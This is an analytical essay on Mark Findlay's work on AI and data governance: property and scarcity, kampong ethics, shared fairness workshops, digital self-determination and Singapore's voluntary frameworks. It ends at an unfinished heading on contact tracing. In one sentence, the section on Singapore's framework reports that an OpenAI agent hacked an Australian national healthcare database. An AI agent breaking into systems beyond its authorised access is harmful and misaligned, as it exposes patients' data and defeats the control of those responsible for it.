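# Mark Findlay on AI governance, data justice and criminal justice

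## From criminology to AI: Findlay's career and view of law

Mark Findlay is a criminologist and law professor who writes on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and the data behind it. After more than twenty years at the University of Sydney, Findlay moved to Singapore Management University (SMU) and directed its law school's Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) from 2020 to the end of 2022. Findlay holds that voluntary ethics codes alone cannot govern AI, that people should have a say over data about them, and that law should serve communities as well as property and markets. Findlay developed this view of law in books on labour and property before CAIDG existed, and the later writing on AI builds on it.

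### From Sydney to Singapore

Findlay held the Chair in Criminal Justice at Sydney and directed the Institute of Criminology there, according to *Mark Findlay*, a short profile from the University of Milan. While setting up the law school at the University of the South Pacific, Findlay wrote *The Globalisation of Crime*, which led to work in international and comparative criminal justice. Findlay took a master's degree at Edinburgh and later became an honorary fellow there. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Mark Findlay* explains the turn to technology as a criminologist's problem: virtual spaces have no courts, police or prisons except in games, so anyone who wants order in them has to rethink where order comes from.

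Findlay was a deputy director of CAIDG from the start and later led it. SMU opened the Centre on 24 September 2018 with a S$4.5 million grant from two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority. According to Singapore Management University's *SMU leverages multi-disciplinary expertise, launches Centre for AI and Data Governance* (2018), the Centre would support a government advisory council whose job was to encourage industry to adopt AI responsibly. The founding director was Goh Yihan, then dean of the law school. As deputy director, Findlay ran a project on the labour force.

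In the June newsletter of the Centre for AI and Data Governance (2020), Goh wrote of handing over the directorship on 1 April 2020. In the same issue, Findlay credited Goh with the Centre's successes and wrote that without Goh's "foresight and energy there would be no CAIDG". *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*, a later notice by the next dean, Lee, dates the handover to 1 January 2020. Goh's date is more likely to be right, because Goh made the handover and wrote about it within three months.

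Jason Grant Allen, a technology lawyer who had joined SMU from the Humboldt University of Berlin, became director on 1 January 2023. Findlay was to stay another year as a research fellow. CAIDG has since merged with SMU's Centre for Computational Law to form the SMU Centre for Digital Law, which Allen directs.

Most of Findlay's papers on AI from the CAIDG years have co-authors, and the Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Our Research*, a dated list, makes it possible to see who worked on what:

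- Josephine Seah worked with Findlay on AI ethics among developers, which produced the method they call shared fairness, and on data in platform work.
- Nydia Remolina, whose other research is on finance, wrote with Findlay on pandemic data and on digital self-determination, the idea that people should take part in managing data about them.
- Jane Loo joined in 2020 and wrote with Findlay on digital courts and on the legitimacy of COVID-19 control technologies.
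- Willow Wong's joint papers with Findlay concern trust, emotion and robots in communities. Wong is also a co-author, with Seah, of Findlay, Seah and Wong's *AI and big data* (2023).

### Law as an agent of scarcity

Findlay came to the subject of property through labour. In *Property, Labour and Legal Regulation*, Findlay (2015) compared regulation in the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, with migrant workers as a main concern. He concluded that more regulation would not make things sustainable, and that regulation had to return from market interests to human values.

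Findlay (2017) made that into a general theory in *Law's Regulatory Relevance?* "Regulatory relevance" is Findlay's term for whether, and for whom, law still shapes behaviour in markets and in technology. Edward Elgar published the book in September 2017, a year before CAIDG opened, and none of its seven chapter titles mentions AI. The publisher's description lists its subjects as the information economy, exploitation through free trade, and the confrontation with terrorist violence. The theory therefore included digital goods from the beginning, but AI was not a declared subject. Findlay and others applied the theory to AI afterwards, and the Edinburgh profile now recommends the book to anyone in law who means to engage with AI.

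The publisher's description and Findlay's abstract only outline the argument. The abstract of his later chapter, *Property abandoned* (2020), states it more fully, and the steps can be reconstructed from these sources.

Findlay's argument begins with the idea that law is "an agent of scarcity". A market can price a thing only if its holder can stop others from getting it for free, and he means that law helps the holder do this. A fence does much of the job for land, but the holder of a song, a formula or a customer list depends almost entirely on intellectual property, contract and criminal law.

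Findlay then borrows terms from Karl Polanyi, an economic historian who argued in the 1940s that markets had become separated from the social relations that once restrained them. Polanyi called land, labour and money "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them in order to sell them. Findlay treats property in the same way. He sees it as fundamentally a relation between people, which "dis-embeds" from social life when law treats it purely as something to trade. Law then becomes a commodity itself, serving exchange and whoever holds the tradable rights. Findlay argues that this creates a deep imbalance of market power, which sustains economic inequality and social fragmentation.

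Findlay seems to argue that law becomes a weaker regulator when it sides with the strongest party in a market. Such a law can look strong, but it loses influence over everybody else. People gain access to property and use it in ways that the old categories of theft and intellectual property do not cover, and states respond by criminalising more of this conduct. The publisher describes this response as a symptom of law's "failing regulatory capacity". For example, law can punish individual copiers without changing what a generation of users thinks it is allowed to do.

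Findlay wants law to put access ahead of protecting exclusive rights. He wants it to "re-embed" property, which means judging a property claim partly by how it changes relations among the people it affects. He links this to Émile Durkheim's idea of a collective conscience, the beliefs and feelings that members of a society share. Property rules would grow out of these beliefs and also help form them.

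Suppose a firm runs an app on which 200,000 people in one city record their bicycle rides. Copying the records costs almost nothing, and one person's use leaves them intact for others, so they are scarce only because law makes them so. The terms of use give the firm wide rights, trade-secret law covers the collection as a whole, and rules against unauthorised access to computers deter rivals from copying it. On Findlay's theory, law has already regulated the situation on the firm's behalf. The firm can now sell the city council a map, made from the cyclists' data, of the junctions where they brake hard.

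A law that followed Findlay would grant access to the riders' records according to need and set the terms of that access. Riders might reuse their own records, and the council might study the dangerous junctions for a fee that covers the firm's costs. The familiar reform of letting each rider own and sell their own records fits badly with the theory, because it creates 200,000 more commodities and leaves 200,000 weak sellers with only one buyer.

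Findlay faces two serious difficulties here. The first is that the firm may have built the app only because it would have exclusive control, and a fee that covers only costs gives the next firm little reason to take the risk. I think the second is worse for him because it comes from the riders' side.

 

A record of a person's rides shows where they live and when their house is empty. To keep this information from the council or a neighbour, the rider needs a right to exclude others, which is the kind of right Findlay wants law to rely on less. A principle of "access" to personal data settles little until someone specifies who gets access. Findlay's later work with Remolina on digital self-determination addresses this problem.

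The publisher's description also conflates the proposal that law should reposition itself with the factual claim that law is already returning to its "communal utility". The factual claim needs evidence from cases in which courts or legislatures widened access and social ties grew stronger as a result.

Edward Elgar prints two endorsements of the book, which are weaker evidence of its quality than independent reviews would be. David S. Wall of the University of Leeds calls it stimulating and provocative. David Llewelyn of King's College London thinks readers should face its questions whether or not they accept its answers. Llewelyn was also a colleague of Findlay's, listed in the 2020 newsletter as a member of CAIDG's intellectual property project.

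### Law as a mask

Findlay wrote the next book, *Globalisation, Populism, Pandemics and the Law* (2021), in the middle of the pandemic. In it, Findlay moves from property to the whole global economy and asks what law can do when markets prove fragile in a crisis. In an interview for Singapore Management University's *Globalisation, Populism, Pandemics and Law* (2021), Findlay said the book started from the observation that populists were blaming globalisation for the world's troubles just as the pandemic was showing how much countries needed one another.

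Findlay's explanation of the mask on the book's cover summarises the 2017 argument. The mask represents law, which has concentrated on private property and the creation of wealth and so hidden the values that should protect society. "There is no doubt that law has sold out," Findlay told the interviewer, but added that this need not last, because fairness, justice and equity still lie behind the rules.

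Data is a new concern. According to the publisher's description, the book discusses surveillance and the dangers of unregulated mass data sharing, and one chapter deals with "secondary data imperialism" in platform economies. The emphasis on who should act has also changed. In 2017 it was on law repositioning itself, but in the interview Findlay looks to communities and individuals, who in Findlay's view depend too heavily on experts they have stopped trusting.

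A historian might object to the idea of a *return* to fairness and equity. Britain's Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, turning common land into private holdings, long before anyone spoke of neo-liberalism. If law has so often sided with property, fairness and equity seem less like its true nature than one side of an old dispute. Findlay's proposals could survive this objection, since a society may choose to put law to a new use. But they would then need a political argument about who has the power to make the change and why they would want to, which an appeal to law's essence would not supply.

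The Australian National University's entry for Findlay's book *Globalisation, Populism, Pandemics and the Law* shows a modest six citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

### Bringing law back into AI governance

*Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory directly to AI. Findlay edited this collection of essays with Jolyon Ford of the Australian National University, Josephine Seah and Dilan Thampapillai. The chapter on secondary data imperialism from his earlier work reappears here under almost the same title, now with Seah as co-author.

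In the ANU College of Law's *Reclaiming a place for the law in the AI age*, Ford said the editors wanted to "bring the 'law' back into 'governance' debates" and counter a tendency to let industry regulate itself voluntarily. Ford called it "too easy, self-serving and short-sighted" to claim that technology moves too fast for law, or that regulation would stifle innovation.

The volume adds legal detail. Damian Clifford, Megan Richardson and Normann Witzleb examine how sensitive inferences, such as a guess about someone's health from their shopping, challenge data protection law. Thampapillai discusses unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain. Will Bateman writes about the coding of legal norms, and Philippa Ryan about the accountability of algorithms on social media. A court or legislature could act on these questions more readily than on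 a call to re-embed property in society.

The collection also exposes a tension in Findlay's position. He argues that law has come to serve markets, yet he turns to law when the market's own ethics codes fail. Findlay can reply that his complaint was always about how people use law. In *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, Findlay and Seah (2020) also argue that voluntary codes hold nobody to account, so decisions that affect freedom and civil liberties need compulsory rules. But compulsory rules can also serve incumbents. A costly licensing scheme for AI, for example, might protect the largest firms from competition. Some further test therefore has to establish whom compulsory rules benefit.

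Rob Clark reviewed the collection in *Intellectual Property Forum*, an Australian and New Zealand journal. In the lines that the publisher, Edward Elgar, quotes, Clark calls it "bursting with ideas" and says it raises many more questions than it answers. Publishers choose the most favourable lines to quote, so this reservation carries some weight.

### The communitarian approach and kampong values

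Findlay proposes the community as that further test. A communitarian approach starts from shared duties and community bonds as well as individual rights. Findlay and Seah draw on Joseph Indaimo, a legal scholar who used Sun Yat-sen's idea of universal brotherhood to argue that a Western, individual view of human rights does not fully explain why people want to protect human dignity. In a footnote, they suggest thinking about people and AI in terms of village values, using the Malay word for village, *kampong*. They think this is more useful than trying to build human values into machines.

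The idea in the footnote grew into a programme in June 2021, when CAIDG launched "AI in Community". Singapore Management University's *SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance launches new research* (2021) presented the programme as a way to design AI with the community in mind as well as the paying client. "Kampong ethics" was the first of its five areas. That November, Findlay explained the idea in a talk for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich. Findlay argued that top-down ethics fails because the people at each stage of production do not share an understanding of which principles come first. Communities should therefore help to set the priorities, so that an AI system's purpose comes more from the place where people use it and less from the market.

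Findlay and Wong gave the fuller version in *Kampong Ethics* (2022). They take from the legal sociologist Roger Cotterrell the view that a community consists of social relationships of trust. A workplace or a group of patients could therefore count as a village, even without shared ancestry or territory. They reject universal ethical frameworks, often Western imports, as a guide to the priorities of very different communities. For them, an "Asian" mode of governance is whichever procedure can build and keep shared trust in the community concerned, so it can differ between communities.

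That last move protects them from stereotype, but it also means that no failure can count against the approach. If the right procedure is whichever one sustains trust, a procedure that lost people's trust was by definition the wrong one. Trust is also an unreliable sign of fair treatment. Residents of a housing estate might trust a camera system that leads guards to stop and question mostly the estate's migrant cleaners, who may have no voice in the "community" that approved it. Individual rights exist partly to protect people in the cleaners' position. Findlay's definition leaves room for those rights, since a communitarian approach adds duties to rights without abolishing them, but it gives no rule for cases where the village and the individual disagree.

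*Kampong Ethics* starts from a proposal about solidarity that still needs to be tested. A test would have a real community set the priorities for a real system, and compare this with a case where the developer sets them. Interest in the question continued after Findlay's directorship ended. In December 2023, Wong, Allen and three other researchers completed a CAIDG paper on auditing AI in Singapore, whose subtitle includes the phrase "community-centric approach".

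## Why ethics principles are not enough: the shared fairness method

Companies, governments and international bodies published many statements of AI ethics in the late 2010s. Findlay and Seah cite a review of 84 of them by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who found agreement on transparency, justice, fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility and privacy. There was much less agreement on what these principles meant or how to act on them. In their 2020 paper, Findlay and Seah explain why such statements fall short and propose a way to make ethics matter to the people who build AI systems.

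### The case against relying on codes

Google, Microsoft, IBM and Tencent were early publishers of AI principles while also developing AI. Findlay and Seah object that the same company then writes the standard, does the work and judges the result. They share critics' worry about "ethics washing", in which a firm promotes its principles as a substitute for legislation. Industry alliances can serve the same purpose. Findlay and Seah quote the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's complaint that technology giants cite their membership of such bodies whenever they want to stifle talk of binding law.

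If even a sincere firm spends an extra month checking its data for bias, a rival that skips the check can deliver earlier and charge less, and a voluntary code imposes no penalty on the rival. Findlay and Seah therefore think it naive to expect companies to keep voluntary standards under market pressure. In a footnote to the longer version of the paper, however, they accept that some companies have given up short-term market advantage to protect their ethical reputation, for example over facial recognition.

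Their last objection is that the principles rarely reach the people who build AI. They say this is because the principles are too abstract for daily technical work and because academics who study ethical regulation have had too little contact with practitioners. One study they cite found that developers knew about the ethical problems in their work but lacked adequate tools or methods from their employers to address them.

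Findlay and Seah rely mostly on other people's scholarship for the objections about authorship and incentives, but they did their own research on the claim about practitioners. They still consider ethics an important guide when people apply it in context. They also want compulsory rules, and they want ethics to develop from the bottom up.

### Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework calls for AI decisions that are explainable, transparent and fair, and for systems that put human interests first. It recommends how businesses should structure governance, set the level of human oversight, manage operations and communicate with stakeholders. The second edition came with a self-assessment checklist and company examples, so it was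 already more practical than most of the 84 documents.

Findlay and Seah object that the framework addresses organisations as a whole and relies on senior managers to put it into effect. This leaves it several steps removed from the engineer who decides which records to leave out of a training set, and from the people the finished system will affect. Findlay and Seah's conversations with practitioners suggested that understanding of the framework was only moderate and uptake was cautious, including among government bodies, which is a problem because compliance is voluntary.

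AI Verify, a testing toolkit, followed the framework in 2022, and a framework for generative AI followed in 2024, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A further version covers AI agents, which plan and take actions on a user's behalf. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the government's 20 May update, which added industry feedback and case studies, some on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

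Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that compliance with the framework remains voluntary, although organisations are legally accountable for what their AI agents do. The new version still addresses organisations, so Findlay and Seah's criticism of its intended audience still applies after six years of revisions.

Pressure for firmer measures grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). Then an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network, and Singapore's members of parliament asked how well their own systems would resist. On 6 October, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards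 for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day, the government answered that existing guidelines and regulations already cover agents and that officials were reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). In early November, it was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

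### How a shared fairness conversation works

Findlay and Seah's alternative starts by treating responsibility as a duty to reach a fair outcome, whereas most codes list it as a principle beside fairness and privacy. They want everyone involved in a decision to hold this duty together, which they call "mutualised responsibility", and they intend it to produce shared fairness. They deny that it makes everyone responsible for everything, because the duty applies to particular decisions and the people who take part in them.

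Suppose a police force gives a contractor ten years of arrest records, and the contractor's team accepts them without asking how officers decided whom to stop. An ordinary code might leave fairness to the compliance officer, but under shared fairness the client who supplied the records, the manager who accepted them and the engineer who loaded them would all be responsible for that decision. Findlay and Seah give no rule for dividing the blame if the three disagree, and they leave open the possibility that individual duties will emerge from the discussion.

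They chose fairness as the central value because they think people can recognise it in a particular case without first agreeing on a definition. The method is a guided conversation. It draws partly on Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that norms should come from open, reasoned discussion free of coercion. Participants begin by describing their own work with AI and data, which also builds trust in the group. The moderator then shows them a list of published principles, and they discuss what the words mean and which principles should come first in a real project. Finally, they consider whether they feel responsible for ethical design and work through hypothetical cases.

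In *Conversations on Ethical AI*, Findlay and Seah (2020) published notes from their first workshop, held on 2 March 2020 with four practitioners: a software engineer at an online marketplace, a specialist in automating routine work, a data manager with a background in marketing, and a former banker who had advised on the financial regulator's AI principles. When asked for the most important principle, one said that people should do no harm, and another said to protect your own reputation and the company's. One participant doubted that the principles below the top three on the list were of much use.

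The first hypothetical case involved biased data and law-enforcement decisions that led to unfair outcomes. The client refused to identify the biases in its earlier decisions. One participant said the designer had been "given a black box". Another suggested either defining the biases and removing them from the data or building the system on abstract data. A third response was to separate the prediction from its use, such as putting people on a watchlist, and ask what problem the system was meant to solve.

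That last response does the most to address the problem, because the technical remedies depend on information that the client is withholding. Suppose two districts have the same size and the same amount of crime, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record 60 offenders there and 30 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate residents of the first district as about twice as risky. The designer can easily measure this gap, but cannot tell from the records alone whether it comes from the patrols or from the residents' conduct. None of the published responses proposes turning down the contract or making disclosure a condition of the work.

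Findlay and Seah also noticed that no participant mentioned existing fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness tools or Google's What-If Tool, although both had launched with some publicity. They asked whether practitioners knew of such tools and considered them workable. We can't tell from the silence of four people. They may not have known about the tools, or they may have sensibly judged that software would not make a secretive client more open.

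### What the pilot found

The workshop was part of a pilot that ran from November 2019 to April 2020 and moved partly online when the pandemic began. Findlay and Seah held focus groups and workshops with young designers at a multinational technology company, private consultants, and developers from state-sponsored organisations. Participants were unsure who was responsible for ethical practice and whether ethical problems arose at their own stage of the development process. They cared about fairness and wanted help spotting problems, but they found the language of the principles hard to use. Groups regularly replaced "non-maleficence" with "harm".

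One participant found dignity and solidarity the "shakiest" principles on the list and wondered whether dignity was just part of privacy. This may be a small problem for Findlay, because his communitarian approach and kampong values depend on people finding such ideas meaningful.

The clearest evidence concerns contracts. A participant doing work for another company said that meeting the contract's terms drove every choice, and that "as long as nothing is flagrant you do what needs to get done". The same person had once objected when colleagues broke a data-transfer protocol. Everyone carried on, including the people who had drafted the protocol, because no other feasible method fitted the contract.

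This story supports Findlay and Seah's account of market pressure, but it is also a problem for their remedy. Someone recognised the breach and spoke up, and people on both sides of the contract knew about it. More conversation among the developers would probably have made no difference unless it had changed the contract. Findlay and Seah come close to this conclusion when they comment on another participant's remark and call ethics in AI contracting "a key issue".

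Some participants saw the market differently. One argued that companies would not become ethical if competition disappeared, because "competition prompts ethics". Another said that an ethical reputation attracts the best workers. Findlay and Seah's own comparison of organisations is consistent with both views. They say a large multinational can afford to lose some business for the sake of its reputation, while a start-up with thin margins tends to deal with ethics only in a crisis.

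The pilot cannot show how common any of this is. Findlay and Seah withheld the total number of participants and the names of their organisations for confidentiality, and they did not try to recruit a representative sample. They also did not measure whether anyone made a different decision after a conversation. The May 2020 version nevertheless states that the pilot "confirmed" that the method helps professionals apply ethical design. The evidence supports only the weaker claim in the later, shorter version, that the method has the potential to help.

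The method also needs approval from the managers whose power it would reduce. Findlay and Seah accept that top and middle managers may be reluctant to share control, and that junior staff may speak less freely with a manager in the room. They suggest offering managers something in return, such as an advantage in recruiting. One organisation approved the workshops because they might improve its internal training. A manager who agrees for that reason may still refuse to let an engineer delay a delivery.

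### Later studies of practitioners

More recent research gives a better idea of what such workshops can achieve. Between January and April 2025, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people for *Brokering Ethics*. All had used the Data Ethics Canvas, one page of questions about the sources, effects and risks of a data project. Most used it in group workshops, much as Findlay and Seah used their list of principles. Interviewees said that discussion helped them identify problems and agree on next steps, and that it drew in technical staff who had shown no interest in ethics.

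The workshops' later effects were much less clear. Several interviewees found that sessions of one to three hours were too short to settle on actions, and facilitators often did not know whether anyone had followed up. Two interviewees did report that the canvas had helped to stop a project because it was too risky. However, this evidence comes largely from supporters, since most interviewees championed the canvas in their organisations and seven worked for the institute that publishes it. Formal evaluation was lacking. Worth and colleagues conclude that participants need enough authority and expertise to act, which is close to Findlay and Seah's point about managers.

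Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question the idea that there is a single gap between principles and practice. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone has a strong moral purpose. Ethical concerns still disappeared, and at different points:

- An interviewee who worked on data-driven investigations had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to profiling by nationality or race.
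- A researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a forced-labour tool, but the fellowship provided neither the resources nor the mandate.
- A technology developer held that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology, and so passed the concern down the chain.

A shared fairness conversation might help the investigator see the risk of profiling and would directly challenge the developer's view, but it would not pay for the researcher's fieldwork. The study also suggests that Findlay and Seah's emphasis on commercial pressure is too narrow, since concerns can disappear even when profit is not the main motive.

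One team did act on its concerns by leaving photographs out of a tool for screening workers. Frontline practitioners wanted the photographs, but the team judged the risk of harm too great. One member said the "luxury of time" in a research institute had made the team's fieldwork and revisions possible. Like Findlay and Seah's study, this one is small and relies on people's own accounts, and neither included the people the systems affect. Findlay and Seah planned to bring in users later.

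### Trust and dependence

Findlay and Wong (2021), in *Trust and Regulation*, argue that trust grows out of healthy social bonds and then guides how people and machines behave towards each other. Governments and companies often justify ethics codes as a way to build public trust, but Findlay and Wong see trust as more than a reward for complying with a code. In their account, emotions influence ethical decisions and help people to share trust. They also describe technology as "an active participant" in bonds of mutual trust.

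Findlay (2021) made a related argument for newspaper readers in *Why do robots have smiley faces?*. He argued that people's fear of AI is real even though it often rests more on imagined risks than actual ones, and that giving a robot a friendly face does not explain how trust forms or fails.

The idea of mutual trust with a machine is open to a strong objection. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that the kind of trust scientists place in one another requires agents who can take responsibility. AI applications cannot, so scientists can only rely on them, and they do so blindly when nobody can see how the applications reached their results. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a dispute among philosophers over whether to extend the concept of trust to AI.

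Koskinen's distinction suits Findlay's earlier work with Seah better than his paper with Wong. In 2020 Findlay and Seah argued that the risk lies in the decisions people make with AI, and that those people should answer for them. If the machine becomes a partner in trust, a firm can more easily blame it for a failure. The social part of Findlay and Wong's theory would still hold if they claimed only that patients trust a clinic's staff and the staff rely on a diagnostic program. Patients would still be vulnerable to the program's errors, but someone would have to answer for choosing it and checking its results. The distinction matters more with AI agents, because they can take many steps before a person checks their work.

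### Generative AI and the case for firmer rules

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT had passed 100 million users, Findlay was interviewed for Hirdaramani's *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?* Findlay urged governments to stop relying solely on ethical frameworks and the goodwill of companies that hold large amounts of data. Countries were moving towards "ethics plus", meaning ethical frameworks backed by stronger legal controls, after many expected data protections had disappeared during the pandemic.

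The main worry was the information chatbots collect about their users. People were "shovelling data into the chatbot", Findlay said, without knowing where their questions went or how the system profiled them. A company might sell this information to advertisers. Findlay wanted the law to protect the data and ensure that users understood how it was used. Singapore has since responded with guidelines. *Singapore introduces generative AI guidelines on use of personal data, chatbots* (Thirunagaran, 2026) reports that they set clearer boundaries on what personal information can go into AI models and how businesses tell users about it.

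Findlay called AI Verify a good starting point but said it might still be too top-down. A company could use it to test a model against ethical principles without learning whether the model's developers had absorbed those principles. An irresponsible company could also test only the practices it was good at.

In the same article, Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority defended the voluntary approach, arguing that benchmarks for fairness or safety often depend on the use and that government has to balance regulation against innovation. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, add that voluntary guidance in Singapore operates alongside contract law, negligence claims and the Personal Data Protection Act, and that the government can legislate quickly if harm appears. They warn that the approach may not suit countries with different institutions,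 and that it is too early to know whether it will succeed.

This is a better defence of flexibility than the claim that companies will regulate themselves, because it relies on the state's ability to intervene. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and a person whom a chatbot has profiled may never know they have grounds to sue. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, still recommended a "practical and flexible approach" to other countries in October 2026, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

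Events in Europe partly support that advice. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, the kind of hard law Findlay wanted alongside ethics. In July 2026, the National Law Review article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" reported that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, so the EU had not given up on binding rules. Until the new dates, however, people affected by high-risk systems will lack those protections.

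Singapore's financial regulator will move slightly earlier. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that the regulator's new guidelines cover every financial institution and take effect on 7 October 2027, with some sections following a year later. Each institution decides how to meet the supervisors' expectations, in proportion to its use of AI. The first expectation is that the board and senior management oversee AI risks, which puts responsibility at the same level of the organisation where Findlay and Seah found it in 2020.

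## Who controls data: self-determination, contact tracing and platform work

Shared fairness brings developers and managers into a conversation about what an AI system should do, but that conversation usually excludes the people whose records the system uses. In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, Remolina and Findlay (2021) ask whether these people, the data subjects, can still determine their own lives in a society that relies on data. They note that attitudes range from treating data as property that people can sell to giving whole communities access to it. They base their own framework on older theories of self-determination. Findlay later developed a version in which digital self-determination gives data subjects duties to their community as well as autonomy.

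### What data subjects decide and what data holders owe

Findlay (2022), in *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, describes data as "messages between people". A message involves at least two parties, so Findlay thinks nobody can sensibly claim all of it. The participants are therefore the data subject, the community in which the data circulates, and the firms or public bodies that hold or use it. They deal with one another in a "safe digital space", where access is open, people treat each other with respect and every user of the data has a duty to keep it safe. The data subjects and their communities judge whether the space is safe.

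Findlay wants data subjects, at a minimum, to learn where their data is. He also wants them to have choices about how holders manage it in each place it ends up.

Findlay, in *Driving Digital Self-determination*, turns this into duties, most of which fall on whoever has the most power over the data. That party should:

- identify everyone with an interest in the data, and keep a register of them;
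- tell these people what it holds and how it uses or means to use it, and keep a log showing that it did so;
- agree practical terms with them, such as a contact person and a time limit for replies;
- confirm regularly that it is complying, if necessary to a data steward whom the participants appoint.

The firm in the earlier example, whose app records bicycle rides, would have to tell the riders and negotiate with them before selling the city council a map of dangerous junctions. They might agree to release data about the junctions but insist that the firm delete the first and last 300 metres of every ride, which would hide where they live. This begins to answer the question of access that Findlay left open in his property theory.

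Data ownership would instead let each rider sell or withhold a record. Findlay rejects it because property disputes over data do not settle the interests that people share in the same data. He also finds consent under data-protection law inadequate, since many such laws protect people only if they act, and people cannot act on uses of their data they haven't been told about. The right to data portability lets people move their data between companies, which gives them some control over where it goes but less over what each company does with it.

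Germany's constitutional court recognises a similar-sounding right to "informational self-determination". But participants in a CAIDG workshop said that digital self-determination should not count as a fundamental or constitutional right, as Zhang (2021) records in *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*. Findlay calls it a consensual form of self-regulation. A rider who loses the negotiation may therefore be unable to seek a remedy in court. In *Ethics, Rule of Law and Pandemic Responses*, Findlay (2020) argued that regulation by principles would lack legitimacy unless people could both take part in decisions and seek legal remedies. Digital self-determination is hard to reconcile with that argument because it provides for participation but not for legal remedies.

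Sara Marcucci and Stefaan Verhulst avoid this problem in a paper whose abstract appears on The Living Library. They present digital self-determination as a complement to consent, ownership and sovereignty, so the older rights remain available when negotiation fails. Findlay accepts that his approach can operate alongside rights-based law, but warns that people may then choose whichever regime suits them.

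### Why a powerful firm would agree

Findlay's main reply is that firms would gain more data with fewer disputes. People who trust a firm may check their own records for errors and share more of them for agreed uses. Firms that refuse can expect more outside regulation. Findlay and Remolina (2020), in *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*, had already made a similar argument, that governments and companies might give up the extra data they gained in the pandemic because doing so would build trust for the next emergency and earn them a reputation for good practice.

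These incentives would work on a hospital that needs accurate records from patients who come back for years, but they would have much less effect on a data broker whose business depends on people not knowing it exists. To get better data, the broker would have to tell millions of people what it sells, and many of them would ask it to stop.

On cost, Findlay compares his proposal to compulsory licensing, under which the law allows others to use a patented invention without the owner's agreement. Patent owners feared losses, he argues, but the market became livelier and more diverse. Even if that history is right, it is an argument for compulsion, since the owners did not license their patents voluntarily.

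Findlay does give the state a role. *Driving Digital Self-determination* names two outside conditions for success: regulators who monitor the arrangement and step in if necessary, and a market that does not "frustrate the empowerment of vulnerable data stakeholders". The second condition comes close to assuming that the problem of unequal power is already solved. Success then depends on the regulators, who can enforce the register and the log only if a law requires both.

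### When individual and community interests conflict

AlgorithmWatch's *Self-Determination in a Networked Society* contains an objection to informational self-determination in general. The objection is that claiming control over data is like claiming sole control over the English language, which all its speakers produce together. Findlay can accept most of this, because he too thinks data is shared. But when people with a legitimate interest in the same data disagree, somebody has to decide what happens.

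Suppose 90 members of a patients' group want to give their records to a university that studies their rare disease, and ten refuse. The disease runs in families, so a cousin's record reveals something about those who refuse, even if the university never sees their own records. Findlay says that the data subject's interests are paramount, but both sides here include data subjects. He proposes that the participants talk to each other, look for likely conflicts early, share information, mediate and compromise. He thinks talking through a conflict can strengthen their bonds. He gives no rule for what to do if the ten still refuse.

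Findlay and Remolina's pandemic paper gave a firmer answer by proposing a data commissioner who would hear complaints, license data technologies and arbitrate between requests for access and the rules protecting data. The commissioner would ideally be independent, with powers set out in legislation. The commissioner could decide the patients' case, and the licences would give even the data broker a reason to cooperate. Including such an arbitrator would strengthen digital self-determination.

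### Trials and policy use

CAIDG tried out the idea in a series of workshops on open finance, in which banks share customers' data with other firms. Bankers, technology firms and regulators from Singapore and Switzerland took part. Zhang (2022) reports in *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination* that participants doubted whether clicking on terms and conditions showed any meaningful knowledge of the risks. They also disagreed about whether data subjects should have the same power over the inferences companies draw about them as over the data they supplied, and left the question open. Companies in Singapore can withhold these inferences, called "opinion data", which may matter more to someone refused a loan than the records behind them.

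Zhang concluded that there might be "a long way to go" before digital self-determination entered mainstream discussion of open finance. The workshops collected expert opinion but did not test whether customers with a say over their data fared better. Ordinary customers were not among the groups invited.

In Switzerland, two government departments reported to the Federal Council in March 2022 on "trustworthy data spaces" based on digital self-determination, and offered a voluntary code of conduct. The idea has spread into new fields faster than anyone has measured its effects. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination's *Resources* page lists the Swiss report beside studies of migration, mobile money, education, tourism and disability. Several of these studies came out in 2024, as the network's *Empowering Our Digital Journey* shows. The one on open finance, for instance, sets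 out a framework for giving customers more control.

### Contact tracing in Singapore

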